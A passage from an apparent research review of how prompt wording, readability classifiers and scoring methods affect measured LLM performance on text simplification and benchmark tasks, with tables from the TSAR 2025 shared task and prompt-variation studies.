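The low percentages partly reflect the classifier. Barayan and colleagues asked three people with experience of teaching English to rate 90 outputs, 15 for each combination of model and target. These are the shares within one level of the target:

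| Target | GPT-4 Turbo, human ratings | GPT-4 Turbo, classifier | Llama 3, human ratings | Llama 3, classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 100% | 60% | 93% | 60% |
| A2 | 87% | 47% | 93% | 67% |
| A1 | 53% | 20% | 67% | 7% |

The human ratings are roughly twice as favorable overall, although they also drop at A1. The classifier seems to rate sentences with hard words as difficult even when the sentence explains them. The raters put "Primary hypersomnias, which are conditions that make people very sleepy, are not common" at B1, but the classifier put it at C1. The classifier also mishandled a text split into three short sentences, rating the whole text B1 but the individual sentences A2, A1 and A2. The human raters put the whole text at A2.

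### The TSAR 2025 shared task

*Findings of the TSAR 2025 Shared Task on Readability-Controlled Text Simplification* (Alva-Manchego, Stodden and colleagues, 2025) describes a shared task, a competition in which teams run their systems on the same data. Twenty teams made 48 submissions, each containing 200 rewrites of English paragraphs. The original paragraphs were at B2 or above, and the rewrites had to reach A2 or B1. Teachers had written one reference for each rewrite.

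Half of the final score came from level error, a third from similarity to the teacher's version, and a sixth from similarity to the source. Level error is the square root of the average squared distance between the requested level and a classifier's estimate. If every text missed the requested level by one, the error would be 1. The organizers measured similarity with MeaningBERT, a model trained on human ratings of how well simplified texts keep the original meaning. They put the three measures on comparable scales, then converted their weighted average to a scale from 1 for the best submission to 48 for the worst.

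| Team | Method | Level error | Similarity to source | Similarity to reference | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EhiMeNLP | Selection from many candidates by several models | 0.000 | 0.902 | 0.845 | 1.00 |
| UoL-UPF | Selection from many candidates by several models | 0.000 | 0.856 | 0.857 | 1.41 |
| HIT-YOU | Selection from candidates by four models | 0.158 | 0.852 | 0.835 | 3.61 |
| Archaeology | Claude Sonnet 4, with up to five attempts guided by level feedback | 0.122 | 0.779 | 0.804 | 6.01 |
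| Cappuccino | Zero-shot prompting | 0.718 | 0.826 | 0.843 | 8.05 |
| HULAT-UC3M | One short prompt for Llama 3 | 0.608 | 0.793 | 0.806 | 9.37 |

Generating many candidates and selecting one clearly worked best under these rules, but most of the advantage was in level error. Cappuccino's zero-shot prompting came within 0.002 of the winner on similarity to the teachers' versions. Extra rounds of work did not guarantee a better result. Systems built from interacting agents had an average final score of 8.48, slightly worse than the average of 7.70 for prompting systems, many of which also selected among candidates.

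*EhiMeNLP at TSAR 2025 Shared Task* (Miyata, Horiguchi and colleagues, 2025) describes the winning system, which ran four kinds of prompt 20 times on each model, kept the candidates closest to the requested level, and chose the one most similar to the source. Both selection steps used the competition's own scoring script. With GPT-5 alone, the level error was 0.200 for a prompt that asked for text one level easier, 0.234 for US school grades, 0.265 for CEFR descriptions, and 0.394 for a list of editing operations. Combining all the prompts and models reduced the error to zero. The GPT-5 results apparently include the selection steps, so they do not show how well GPT-5 matches a requested level with a single answer.

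Hayakawa, Khallaf and colleagues (2025), who placed second with the system described in *UoL-UPF at TSAR 2025 Shared Task*, also discarded candidates that the official classifier placed at the wrong level. Their four prompts for whole paragraphs supplied 39, 45, 47 and 44 of the 200 final texts, and the other 25 came from simplifying sentence by sentence. No single wording was best for most paragraphs, which is a good reason to generate with several prompts if the extra computation is acceptable.

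A level error of zero means perfect agreement with the classifier. When the organizers ran the classifier on the teachers' versions, the average error was about 0.6. Either the teachers often missed the level or the classifier often misjudged it, and the competition included no human evaluation of the systems' outputs that could show which.

The competition also produced two comparisons of short and long prompts. Sanchez-Gomez, Moreno and colleagues (2025), in *HULAT-UC3M at TSAR 2025 Shared Task*, gave Llama 3 either brief descriptions of the three lowest levels or detailed descriptions and examples of all six. The brief prompt led to a smaller level error (0.608 against 0.682) and output slightly closer to the references. The models they tested often produced B1 text when asked for A2.

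Barbu, Lipska-Dieck and Lindner compared short prompts, descriptive prompts, and descriptive prompts with examples on seven models. In their abstract in the Association for Computational Linguistics' *Proceedings of the Fourth Workshop on Text Simplification, Accessibility and Readability* (2025), they report that descriptive prompts without examples did best on all seven. A moderate description helped, but adding examples to it did not.

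### Control tokens and linguistic cues

Phrases such as "easy to read" are vague, so some researchers train models to respond to numbers instead. They add a control token to the input, which is a short code that names a property and its value, such as a Flesch-Kincaid grade of 5. In *Taming CATS*, Hubarava and Gao (2026) fine-tuned models with 1 to 14 billion parameters to follow these codes. During testing, they set each code to the grade of the human reference and measured how far the output's grade was from it.

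On sentences from public administration, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters missed the readability target by an average of 6.46 grades with prompting alone and 2.18 after fine-tuning. Qwen3-8B missed it by 1.03 grades after fine-tuning. On medical texts, however, the smallest Llama model's error rose from 3.45 grades with prompting alone to 3.96 after fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning improved some of the other scores and worsened others. For the larger Llama model on the administrative sentences, SARI rose from 23.03 to 41.81 while LENS fell from 69.34 to 55.42. The prompted baseline was also weak, because every model received the same complicated template. Without fine-tuning, the Qwen and Mistral models often responded with empty, malformed or repetitive text, so Hubarava and Gao could not score them. They acknowledge that simpler prompts might have worked better.

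An earlier attempt shows that training a model with numerical readability scores is not enough by itself to make it hit a target. Farajidizaji and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on ChatGPT's paraphrases, giving it the Reading Ease scores of the source and target. The tuned model's output fell in the requested band 16.3% of the time, less often than the output of the untuned Llama 2 when the targets were described in words.

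A prompt can also tell the model why a sentence is difficult. In August 2026, Tareh, Saggion and Bott tested this idea in *SimpCue* with Qwen3-8B on Catalan, Spanish and Italian. One prompt gave general advice on easy reading. Another added cues that experts had assigned to the sentence, such as avoiding technical terms or replacing passive verbs, and a third added cues that a classifier had predicted.

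| Test sentences | SARI, no cues | SARI, expert cues | SARI, predicted cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catalan (97) | 39.28 | 39.47 | 40.23 |
| Spanish (46) | 41.54 | 39.65 | 39.50 |
| Italian (37) | 37.73 | 38.06 | 39.12 |
| All (180) | 39.54 | 39.22 | 39.81 |

The differences are small and reverse in Spanish. Predicted cues did slightly better than expert ones overall, which would be surprising if cues helped by giving accurate information about the sentence. Tareh and colleagues found no clear statistical difference in SARI between the three prompts. Their manual review was more encouraging, as outputs written with cues were often better divided into sentences and more likely to address the reader directly. Either change may add little to a SARI score computed with a single reference.

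### Prompts that name their own scoring formula

P8 requires a Flesch Reading Ease of at least 80. If researchers then use a Flesch formula to judge the output, the test ignores the same aspects of readability as the instruction. A text can score high without being easier to understand, as with the eyes sentence, which passed 80 after a simple split.

One of Barayan and colleagues' sentences shows that the formula can also penalize a helpful explanation. Experts rated "There are two main kinds of charter: bareboat and skippered" as C1, presumably because few learners know the two boating terms. GPT-4 Turbo's version for B1 explains that a bareboat rental comes without a crew and a skippered one with a captain. The middle row below is a made-up alternative that splits the sentence and explains nothing:

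| Version | Words | Sentences | Syllables | Reading Ease | Grade Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 10 | 1 | 13 | 86.7 | 3.65 |
| "There are two main kinds of charter. One is bareboat. One is skippered." | 13 | 3 | 16 | 98.3 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4 Turbo's version, which explains both terms | 29 | 1 | 34 | 78.2 | 9.55 |

For the split version, the calculation is 206.835 − 1.015 × (13 / 3) − 84.6 × (16 / 13) = 98.3. Splitting adds almost 12 points but doesn't help a reader who doesn't know what "bareboat" means. The version that would help this reader loses more than 8 points and misses P8's target. Its Grade Level is almost six grades higher than the source's.

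A formula score is still a fair test of whether a model can follow a numerical instruction, which is how Hubarava and Gao use it. But it is poor evidence that one prompt produces more readable text than another, especially if only one of the prompts names the formula. Scoring with the other Flesch formula does not solve this problem, since both formulas depend on sentence length and syllables per word.

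The same circularity is stronger when a program uses the scoring tool to select outputs, as the leading TSAR systems did. With enough candidates, the program will probably find one that the classifier accepts, even if the model cannot predict the classifier's output. The classifier was public and this use was allowed, but the resulting level errors of zero cannot be compared directly with the errors of systems that never used the classifier.

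An independent test would measure comprehension, or at least use human ratings. Belem, Glenn and colleagues analyzed about 1,200 human judgments of readability and found that information content and topic strongly affected them. They also compared 15 traditional readability measures with five model-based ones. Four of the model-based measures consistently ranked among the top four for agreement with the human judgments, while the best traditional measure had an average rank of 7.8.

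### Orders to preserve content

Measuring the effect of an instruction to preserve content requires two templates that differ only in that instruction. The closest experiments do not include such a pair. All four of Barayan and colleagues' prompts require the output to keep the core message without changing its meaning, and all three of Tareh and colleagues' prompts forbid adding new information. Keeping the instruction the same across prompts makes each study's other comparisons fairer, but leaves the instruction's effect unknown.

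Papandreou, Bakker and Kamps tested prompts that pointed out the jargon in medical texts, where losing a detail could be dangerous. According to their abstract in the same workshop proceedings, highlighting jargon did not consistently improve the simplifications. When it did help, it often made the text less readable, and the gain depended on the model. Human evaluation suggested that a simple prompt could work just as well. Pointing out difficult terms is related to, but different from, ordering the model to preserve them.

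*Less Back-and-Forth* (Ghosh, May 2026) reports a much larger benefit from detailed instructions. Ghosh gave ChatGPT, Claude and Grok tasks in summarization, explanation, planning and coding. Each task had a short raw prompt, such as "Summarise this", and a version expanded with a checklist covering the model's role or rules, the context, and the format of the answer. The average score was 5.67 out of 8 for raw prompts and 7.50 for checklist prompts. In summarization alone, it rose from 6.00 to 7.67.

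The checklist version of one summarization prompt specified a non-expert student as the reader, simple language, fewer than 100 words and a single paragraph. It contained no order to preserve the facts, and the word limit makes omissions more likely. Ghosh did not test the parts of the checklist separately. The coding comparison also changed the task, from "Generate code for user input" to a request for a program that recognizes palindromes. The study's own team scored the outputs, without independent raters blind to which prompt produced each answer. The result is reasonable evidence that vague requests get worse answers than specific ones, but not evidence about content preservation.

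The constraint prompt of Perstin and colleagues told the model to preserve content, but it also limited sentence length and vocabulary, which could equally explain its higher SARI.

A useful experiment would add the same order to preserve content to several base prompts and ask readers to count missing, altered and invented facts. It would also need to measure simplification, because a model can preserve everything by copying the source.

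### Where the conflict between simplicity and fidelity comes from

Farajidizaji and colleagues found that BERTScore similarity to the source fell as the distance between the source and target readability levels grew. Some of this drop comes from the score itself rather than from a trade-off between simplicity and fidelity, because a text cannot become much simpler while keeping the same words.

Barayan and colleagues compared an automatic similarity score with human judgments of meaning for the same 45 outputs per model. Raters found the main idea lost in 14.07% of their judgments of Llama 3 and only 3.70% of those of GPT-4 Turbo, even though Llama 3 had the higher average similarity (79.92 versus 67.41). GPT-4 Turbo had rewritten more heavily but usually kept the main idea. For example, its useful explanation of the boat charters had a similarity of only 0.60.

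Measures of factual consistency can fail in the opposite direction, by giving a high score to an output that is true but omits nearly everything important. Flan-T5-small reduced a sentence about a parent who enforces rules through guilt and manipulation to "This is a parent." AlignScore, which checks whether the source supports the output, gave this 0.97 out of 1.

The same similarity measure can rise against one text and fall against another. Hayakawa and colleagues always chose the candidate most similar to the source from those that had passed the level filter. For A2 texts, this raised similarity to the source from 0.836 to 0.896 but lowered similarity to the teachers' versions from 0.840 to 0.814. The teachers had evidently moved further from the original wording than the most source-like candidates did. Hayakawa and colleagues also found that MeaningBERT penalized helpful sentence splitting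 and overrated some texts with errors of meaning when their structure matched the reference.

The conflict between reaching a readability target and preserving content also depends partly on the model. Human raters judged that GPT-4 Turbo reached the target level 80% of the time and Llama 3 84.4% of the time, but Llama 3 lost the main idea nearly four times as often. A more capable model can therefore simplify a text while losing less of its meaning, and changing the scoring would not remove that difference.

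At A1, the lowest level, the difficulty lies mostly in the task. GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 together failed to reach A1 in 11 of the human-rated cases, and in nine of those the raters judged that the source sentence could not be adapted to that level. According to the CEFR, A1 readers can understand very short texts a phrase at a time. To suit them, a sentence about a rare medical condition has to either lose most of its content or become a longer explanation. A prompt that demands both A1 and complete preservation in one short sentence may therefore be impossible for any writer to satisfy.

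## Large studies of prompt variation and the part played by scoring

Eleven templates are a small sample of the ways to phrase one request. Other researchers have run hundreds or thousands of prompt variants over dozens of tasks, which gives a better idea of how much wording usually matters. Nearly all of these tasks have short, fixed answers, though, and part of the variation in results comes from how programs score them.

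### Formats with the same meaning

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) report the best-known figure in this field, a gap of 76 accuracy points between prompts that differ only in layout. To measure the effect of choices that should make no difference, they kept the instruction and demonstrations the same and changed only details such as the capitalization of labels like "Answer", the punctuation and spacing around them, and the numbering of the options (A and B, or I and II).

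Their main experiment tested Llama 2 and Falcon models on 53 tasks, 34 classification and 19 multiple choice, using ten random formats per task. The median gap between the best and worst format was 7.5 points, about a tenth of the widely cited figure. However, a fifth of the tasks had a gap of at least 15 points in every Llama 2 setting.

The gap between the best and worst scores tends to grow as researchers try more formats. Going from 10 formats to 20 would widen it by at least five points for about 17% of tasks, so gaps from studies with different numbers of templates are hard to compare. With 320 formats, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 had a median gap of 17.1 points and a maximum of 87.6, while GPT-3.5 had a median of 6.4 and a maximum of 56.2. The standard deviation depends less on the number of templates, and its median across 500 formats was about 4 points.

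Running 320 formats on every test item takes a lot of compute, so Sclar and colleagues wrote a search program called FormatSpread. It tries formats on small batches of items and gives more batches to those that look best, then uses the second half of its runs to look for the worst. For a task with 2,500 test items, it estimated the gap between the best and worst formats to within two points using 5% of the 800,000 possible runs.

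A format that suits one model often does not suit another. When one format beat another on one model, it also did so on a second model only 56% to 61% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Changing the format can also change which model scores higher. When either the 13- or the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model led the other by at least two points with one format, there was a 14% chance that the other model would lead by at least two points with a different format.

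None of the 53 tasks involves free text. In a supplementary test, Sclar and colleagues added ten tasks with very short answers, such as giving a synonym, and 17 that require a sentence, such as continuing a story. They ran the sentence tasks only on the smallest Llama 2 model. With five demonstrations, a quarter of these tasks had a gap of at least 9.8 points out of 100 in ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that the output and the reference share in the same order. A quarter also had a gap of at least 9 points in BERTScore. Wording therefore changes the scores of written sentences too, but Sclar and colleagues warn that these scores are noisy and that a lower one doesn't always mean worse text.

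### Paraphrased instructions and model rankings

Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, changed the instruction itself. They had GPT-3.5 write paraphrases and removed the faulty ones by hand, which left an average of 240 per task for ten simple language tasks and 175 per task for 15 harder ones, mostly about reasoning. For 14 more tasks, they used 7 to 12 instructions written by people. They tested 16 instruction-tuned open models and, on a smaller scale, four OpenAI models, collecting about 6.5 million answers across the 39 tasks.

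Very small edits had large effects, and the direction depended on the model. In a task where the model must write a word without a certain letter, replacing "excludes" with "lacks" in the instruction lowered the accuracy of Flan-T5-large by an average of 28 points and raised that of the larger Flan-T5-XL by 46. Cohen and colleagues likewise found that two sizes of Flan-T5 performed best with different templates.

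To find out whether templates rank the models in the same order, Mizrahi and colleagues calculated Kendall's W. If m templates each rank n models, and Rᵢ is the sum of the ranks that model i receives, then

W = 12 × Σ(Rᵢ − average R)² / (m² × (n³ − n))

Suppose three models are ranked under each of three templates. If all three rankings agree, the rank sums are 3, 6 and 9, and W = 12 × 18 / 216 = 1. If two rankings agree and the third is reversed, the sums are 5, 6 and 7, and W = 12 × 2 / 216 = 0.11.

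W ranged from 0.27 to 0.54 on the simple language tasks, from 0.63 to 0.87 on the harder ones, and from 0.32 to 0.91 on the tasks with human-written instructions. On one of the harder tasks, the model T0pp ranked first with one paraphrase and ninth with another. A ranking from a single template is unreliable on many of these tasks.

However, rank measures ignore the size of the differences between systems, so a swap between two nearly equal systems counts as much as a swap between two very unequal ones. *Understanding Evaluation Illusion in Diffusion Large Language Models* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) provides an example. Diffusion language models start with a masked answer and fill in the words in any order, and several methods speed this up by filling in many words at once. Across six templates for a set of mathematics problems, the rankings of these methods had an average correlation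 of 0.539 on one model and 0.495 on another.

A method called Elastic-Cache beat the slow baseline by 0.46 points with one template and trailed it by 0.76 points with another. On a test set of 1,319 problems, the 0.46-point lead is only about six more correct answers. The averages over all templates are more informative, and they show that every fast method was slightly less accurate than the baseline on both models.

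Only a few of Mizrahi and colleagues' 39 tasks require a model to write a word or sentence of its own, and none requires it to rewrite a text. Some of the lowest scores also look like scoring failures. In one task, the model chooses which of two words rhymes with a third, so guessing would be right half the time. Falcon-Instruct scored 74% with its best paraphrase but averaged only 17%. An older OpenAI model, text-davinci-002, went from 8% to 85% when a colon replaced a comma in the prompt. The 8% score is so far below chance that the model was probably giving answers the scoring program did not recognize.

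### Thousands of variants of each question

The largest of these studies is *DOVE* (Habba, Arviv and colleagues, 2025). It changed five parts of the prompt together: the numbering of the options (6 settings), the separator between them (7), their order (6), the phrasing of the instruction (13), and whether the prompt had demonstrations (2). Each question therefore had 6,552 variants. The study used 100 questions from each of 78 datasets and collected 250 million answers from Llama, OLMo and Mistral models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

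All the questions are multiple choice. Habba and colleagues left out summarization and translation because those tasks have so many correct outputs that they are hard to score.

On HellaSwag, a test of everyday knowledge, OLMo's accuracy ranged from 1% to 99%. This range may have little to do with wording, because one option-order setting puts the correct answer first in every question. A model that always picked the first option would score 100% with that setting and 0% if the correct answer always came later. Phrasing alone had a much smaller effect. When Habba and colleagues averaged over all the other settings, Mistral's accuracy differed by 8 points between phrasings. Demonstrations made scores more stable, but accuracy still varied by more than 20 points in the datasets the researchers examined most closely.

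*A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) reports similar instability when only the character between demonstrations changes. The researchers tried 30 characters, including "&" and "#", on three instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and scores on three multiple-choice benchmarks varied considerably.

### How the scoring method changes the result

There are two common ways to score a multiple-choice answer automatically. Likelihood scoring takes the option that the model gives the highest probability as its answer. Text matching lets the model write freely, then checks whether the output matches the correct answer.

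Sclar and colleagues scored models both by likelihood and by matching the start of the output. The median gap between formats was 7.5 points with likelihood scoring and between 12 and 28 points with matching, depending on the model. Much of the increase seems to come from outputs that match none of the options. In the Falcon models, the correlation between accuracy and the share of outputs that matched any option was at least 0.93.

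The scoring method can determine which format looks better. On one task about stereotypes, removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6% with likelihood scoring but lowered it from 61.2% to 33.2% with text matching.

Models may be more consistent than their scores suggest. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Flaw or Artifact?* by having another language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, judge the answers. It saw the question, the correct answer and the model's answer, and decided whether the two answers matched. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 templates each. Three of the benchmarks are multiple choice. The other three have open answers, but these are short phrases, facts or mathematical results.

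The most striking change was in Gemma-2, a model with 9 billion parameters. Under likelihood scoring, its accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, ranged from 25% to 90%, with a standard deviation of 0.28. With the judge, it averaged 90.3%, with a standard deviation of only 0.005. The range of 0.17 that Hua and colleagues report for the judged scores must be a mistake, because twelve scores that span 0.17 have a standard deviation of at least 0.17 / √24 = 0.035, seven times the reported one. A range of 0.017 would fit the reported standard deviation.

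The scores are probably low because the templates ask for different kinds of answers. One requires the form "I have chosen option [choice]", so a model that follows it would start with "I". If a program compares the probabilities of the option letters at that point, it is comparing letters that the model was not about to write.

The judge also made the ranking of models more stable. The table gives the average rank correlation between pairs of templates, with the same models in both columns:

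| Benchmark | Kind of answer | Automatic scoring | Language model as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | Multiple choice | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | Multiple choice | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | Multiple choice | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| NarrativeQA | Short phrase about a story | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| MATH | Mathematical result | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| SimpleQA | Short fact | None available | 0.81 |

The judge made no difference on MATH because the automatic scoring there already recognizes equivalent expressions. The scoring therefore needs to accept different forms of the same answer, which a good set of rules can do as well as a language model. On GPQA, which has very hard science questions, the ranking remained unstable even with the judge. Hua and colleagues report a correlation of 0.90 on GPQA for all seven models, but those seven include stronger models, and models that differ more in performance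 are easier to rank.

The conclusion that sensitivity is largely an artifact of scoring is convincing for average accuracy on questions with known answers, but less so for individual questions. Three students checked one model's answers, produced with each of the 12 templates, to 50 questions per benchmark. The model was right with some templates and wrong with others on 27% of the questions overall and 48% of the GPQA questions.

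### Why better scoring solves only part of the problem for rewriting

A fair scoring method should treat "B", "Option B" and "I have chosen option B" alike, because they are the same answer. Two simplifications of one sentence are seldom equivalent. Flan-T5-base, for example, copied most of the ASSET sentences with some templates and rewrote most of them with others. A judge should not give a copied sentence and a simplified one the same readability score, since a reader would notice the difference.

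Scoring can still exaggerate the effect of a template on rewriting. In the earlier made-up example, leaving a list of hard words in front of a good simplification halved its SARI score, but a judge told to look only at the final sentence would have ignored the list. SARI and ROUGE-L also penalize a good rewrite that uses different words from the references, so a judge might reduce the spread in scores between templates that produce equally good but differently worded sentences.

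Scoring can also understate how sensitive a model is to the prompt template. SARI scores barely differed between the templates that made Pegasus-large copy and those that did not, so better scoring would make that model appear more sensitive.

Simplifications are also harder to judge than ARC answers. Agreement between the judge and people, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.98 on ARC but 0.67 on NarrativeQA, where answers are short phrases. Kappa corrects for chance agreement, and 1 is perfect. The students agreed with one another only slightly better on NarrativeQA, at 0.69 on a similar measure, so the judge was almost as consistent as people. Even people disagree more when the answer is not a letter, and a rewritten sentence leaves still more room for disagreement.

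The wording of the judge's prompt could be another source of variation. Hua and colleagues compared two judges, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o-mini, and got almost the same average scores on ARC. The one odd result was that the standard deviation of Gemini's scores was 0.020 when Gemini judged its own answers and 0.005 when GPT-4o-mini judged them. They did not test several wordings of the judging prompt, so their experiment does not show how much that wording matters.

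The wording of the judge's prompt probably matters more for simplification than for tasks with a correct answer. A judge's prompt for those tasks only has to ask whether an answer matches the correct one, while a prompt for judging simplifications has to explain how much loss of meaning is acceptable in return for easier reading. Different templates could easily score highest under "Rate how easy this is to read" and "Rate how well this simplifies the source". A fair test would keep the simplifications fixed and change only the judge's instructions.

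### When the best template depends on the sentence

Changing the template can leave the average score the same while changing the results for individual examples. The master's thesis *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) distinguishes global variance, which is the variation between the templates' average scores, from local variance, which is the variation between the scores that one example gets with different templates.

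The table below gives made-up quality scores for four simplified sentences. Templates A and B have the same average score, but their scores differ on every sentence. Template C scores 10 points lower than A on every sentence.

| Sentence | Template A | Template B | Template C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 30 | 80 |
| 2 | 30 | 90 | 20 |
| 3 | 80 | 40 | 70 |
| 4 | 40 | 80 | 30 |
| Average | 60 | 60 | 50 |

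Switching from A to B changes the typical sentence's score by 50 points, but this change doesn't show in the averages. Switching from A to C lowers the average but affects each sentence much less.

Sadrieh measures this with the interaction fraction:

interaction fraction = 1 − (gap between the best and worst template averages) / (average gap between the best and worst score for one example)

For A and B, this is 1 − 0/50 = 100%, so which template is better depends entirely on the sentence. For A and C, it is 1 − 10/10 = 0%, because the same template is always better.

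To measure the fraction on real tasks, Sadrieh trained two Llama and two Qwen models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, to follow instructions. The 11 test datasets were new to the models and had 5 to 15 human-written templates each. The fraction averaged 54%, so more than half of the typical gap between templates on a single example disappeared when Sadrieh compared only the template averages. It was above 70% on tests of word meaning and of whether one text follows from another, but only 15% on HellaSwag, where a few templates were bad for nearly every example. The 54% comes from a ratio of gaps, so it is not a share of statistical variance, although the thesis describes it as a share of variability.

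All the test datasets have closed answers, so the figure may differ for rewriting. But the same kind of interaction seems to occur in simplification. In the TSAR competition, for example, no single prompt used by Hayakawa and colleagues produced the best candidate for most of the texts.

An interaction can also make equally good templates look different on a small test set. Suppose two templates have the same true accuracy but give different results on 30% of items. On a random sample of 100 items, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of √(0.30 / 100), or 5.5 percentage points. Mizrahi and colleagues and Habba and colleagues used 100 items per task or dataset, so some of the differences they found between templates are probably due to chance. A larger test set would reduce these chance differences in average scores, but the results for individual items would still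 depend on the template.

Hua and colleagues found that likelihood scoring exaggerates differences between templates, whereas Sadrieh found smaller differences with likelihood scoring than with ROUGE-L. Both can be right, because Hua and colleagues compared likelihood scoring with a judge and Sadrieh compared it with ROUGE-L. Sadrieh argues that likelihood scoring hides sensitivity because the program supplies the possible answers, whereas in ordinary use the model has to write one. Text matching and ROUGE-L penalize an answer in an unexpected form, but a judge can accept it. Accepting such an answer is realistic if the reader is a person, who can understand "I would go with the second one", but not if it goes to a program that expects the letter B.

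Sadrieh also tried to reduce local variance through training. When a model learns the same example in several phrasings, each phrasing produces its own adjustments to the weights. In the smallest Llama model, at least two phrasings produced opposite adjustments to 57% of the weights. Sadrieh's methods keep only the adjustments in the stronger direction for each weight. This roughly halved the local variance of the two small models but narrowed the gap between the best and worst template averages much less. The methods lost their advantage over other training methods in the two larger models, where training changed only a small set of added weights.

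More consistent answers are not always better. Sadrieh examined six difficult examples by hand. In four of them, a model trained this way gave the same answer with every template, and in one of those four the answer was wrong.

### Evidence on newer models

There is little direct evidence on whether the strongest current models remain sensitive to prompt wording when they write longer texts. The large studies used older or smaller models and tested them mostly on questions with fixed answers.

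*Beyond Poetry* (2026) provides one of the few recent results on creative writing. It tested five models on writing *maqamat*, a classical Arabic form of rhymed prose, comparing a plain request, a prompt with rules and a prompt with examples. Examples improved GPT-4o's overall score by 0.54, while GPT-5.4-mini scored about the same with all three prompts. The rules and examples made the weaker open models less reliable. These results fit the idea that better models depend less on the prompt, but they come from a single comparison on an unusual task, and GPT-5.4-mini is a small model. The three prompts also give the model different amounts of information, so the experiment does not test whether equivalent wordings produce equally good texts.

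Perstin and colleagues' experiment on simplifying news articles has the same limitation. Most of their models' SARI scores changed by several points with the prompt, but the prompts contained different instructions. For instance, only one limited sentence length, and a model that did not follow that instruction would be worse, even if its scores were more stable.

*Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2026) covers far more prompt variants, 132,000 in all. Prompts that scored well also produced less variable results, which the researchers attribute to precise technical terms and explicit instructions. A program that rewrote prompts along these lines reduced the variance in code generation by up to 40.7%. However, part of the link between high scores and low variance may be arithmetic. If a result can only pass or fail, its variance is p × (1 − p), where p is the pass rate. This is 0.25 when half the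 results pass and 0.09 when 90% do, so once the pass rate is above one half, raising it further lowers the variance. The result may not carry over to sentence simplification, because a simplified sentence doesn't clearly pass or fail the way tested code does.

*From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), a review, argues that later models need fewer carefully chosen examples but are still affected by phrasing, the requested output format and the available tools. This is plausible, but the review does not measure the effect. A proper test would give a current model many equivalent requests to simplify the same texts and have readers compare the results without knowing which request produced them.

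## Comparing prompted models with fine-tuned ones

Prompting a model takes little work, while fine-tuning requires example pairs and computing time. Cohen, Bul and their coauthors needed five to ten hours on one graphics processor to fine-tune each of their nine models. Researchers compare the two approaches to find out whether fine-tuning is worth the extra work, and they often report a single score for each. But a prompted model has a score for each template, so the size of the gap depends on which score they report.

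Flan-T5-base has a SARI of 37.92 on ASSET after fine-tuning by Cohen and colleagues. When prompted, it scores 1.69 points lower with the best of the eleven templates (P0), 7.58 lower on average, and 13.26 lower with the worst (P1). The largest gap is more than half the difference in SARI between copying a source and rewriting it as a person would. Testing only one template could therefore make fine-tuning seem barely useful or indispensable, depending on the template.

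The next table repeats the comparison for all nine models on ASSET. The last three columns give the prompted SARI minus the fine-tuned SARI.

| Model | Fine-tuned SARI | Best template | Average of 11 | Worst template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART-base | 36.13 | −9.25 | −11.22 | −14.69 |
| BART-large | 37.96 | −6.35 | −12.34 | −16.15 |
| T5-base | 35.38 | −0.33 | −6.66 | −12.35 |
| T5-large | 35.41 | +0.77 | −1.63 | −3.55 |
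| Flan-T5-base | 37.92 | −1.69 | −7.58 | −13.26 |
| Flan-T5-large | 37.91 | −1.60 | −6.89 | −11.91 |
| Pegasus-large | 35.67 | −9.30 | −11.55 | −12.55 |
| Pegasus-xsum | 33.80 | +0.72 | −3.20 | −8.68 |
| ProphetNet | 38.01 | −0.25 | −1.69 | −5.61 |

Six of the nine models come within two points of their fine-tuned versions or pass them when prompted with their best templates, but six of the nine trail by more than six points when their scores are averaged over the templates. Readers can check both results only because the study includes every template's score.

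LENS gives nearly the opposite result for the two Flan-T5 models. Flan-T5-large scores higher than its fine-tuned version (47.87) with all eleven templates, and Flan-T5-base does so with ten. With the remaining template, P0, Flan-T5-base scores 41.14, against 48.29 for its fine-tuned version. P0 has the highest SARI, so choosing a template by SARI would mean using the only one that gives a lower LENS score than fine-tuning.

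Copying does not explain this lead. Unchanged ASSET sentences get a LENS of about 60, judging by BART-base, which copied 93% of them. With P6, Flan-T5-base copied 23% and scored 64.47, so its edited sentences must have averaged about 66:

0.23 × 60 + 0.77 × E = 64.47, so E ≈ 66

The training data may explain why the fine-tuned versions do badly on LENS. Cohen and colleagues kept only pairs in which the simple sentence had 40% to 95% as many words as the original, with an average of 70%, so the models had no examples of simplifications that keep the original length. Shortening earns SARI points for deletion, but the people whose ratings LENS predicts may have objected to missing content. This can only be part of the explanation, because the fine-tuned T5 and Pegasus models learned from the same pairs and score between 57 and 63 on LENS.

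### Cases where a prompt beats fine-tuning

Cohen and colleagues describe T5-large with P2 on ASSET as a rare exception in which a prompt equals or beats fine-tuning on SARI, and write that this does not happen elsewhere. Their full tables contain 19 such cases among the 297 results:

| Model and test set | Templates that beat fine-tuning | Best SARI, prompted / fine-tuned | BERTScore, prompted / fine-tuned | LENS, prompted / fine-tuned |
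|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-large, ASSET | 2 | 36.18 / 35.41 | 44.43 / 87.04 | 5.07 / 59.81 |
| Pegasus-xsum, ASSET | 1 | 34.52 / 33.80 | 37.17 / 87.54 | 57.97 / 62.46 |
| T5-base, medical texts | 1 | 38.00 / 33.43 | 6.48 / 44.97 | 32.96 / 45.69 |
| T5-large, medical texts | 11 | 38.22 / 33.22 | 10.99 / 44.87 | 3.54 / 48.53 |
| Pegasus-xsum, medical texts | 4 | 29.17 / 27.09 | 22.65 / 49.94 | 47.99 / 55.35 |

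The prompted BERTScore and LENS figures belong to the template with the best SARI (P2 in the case of the tie on ASSET).

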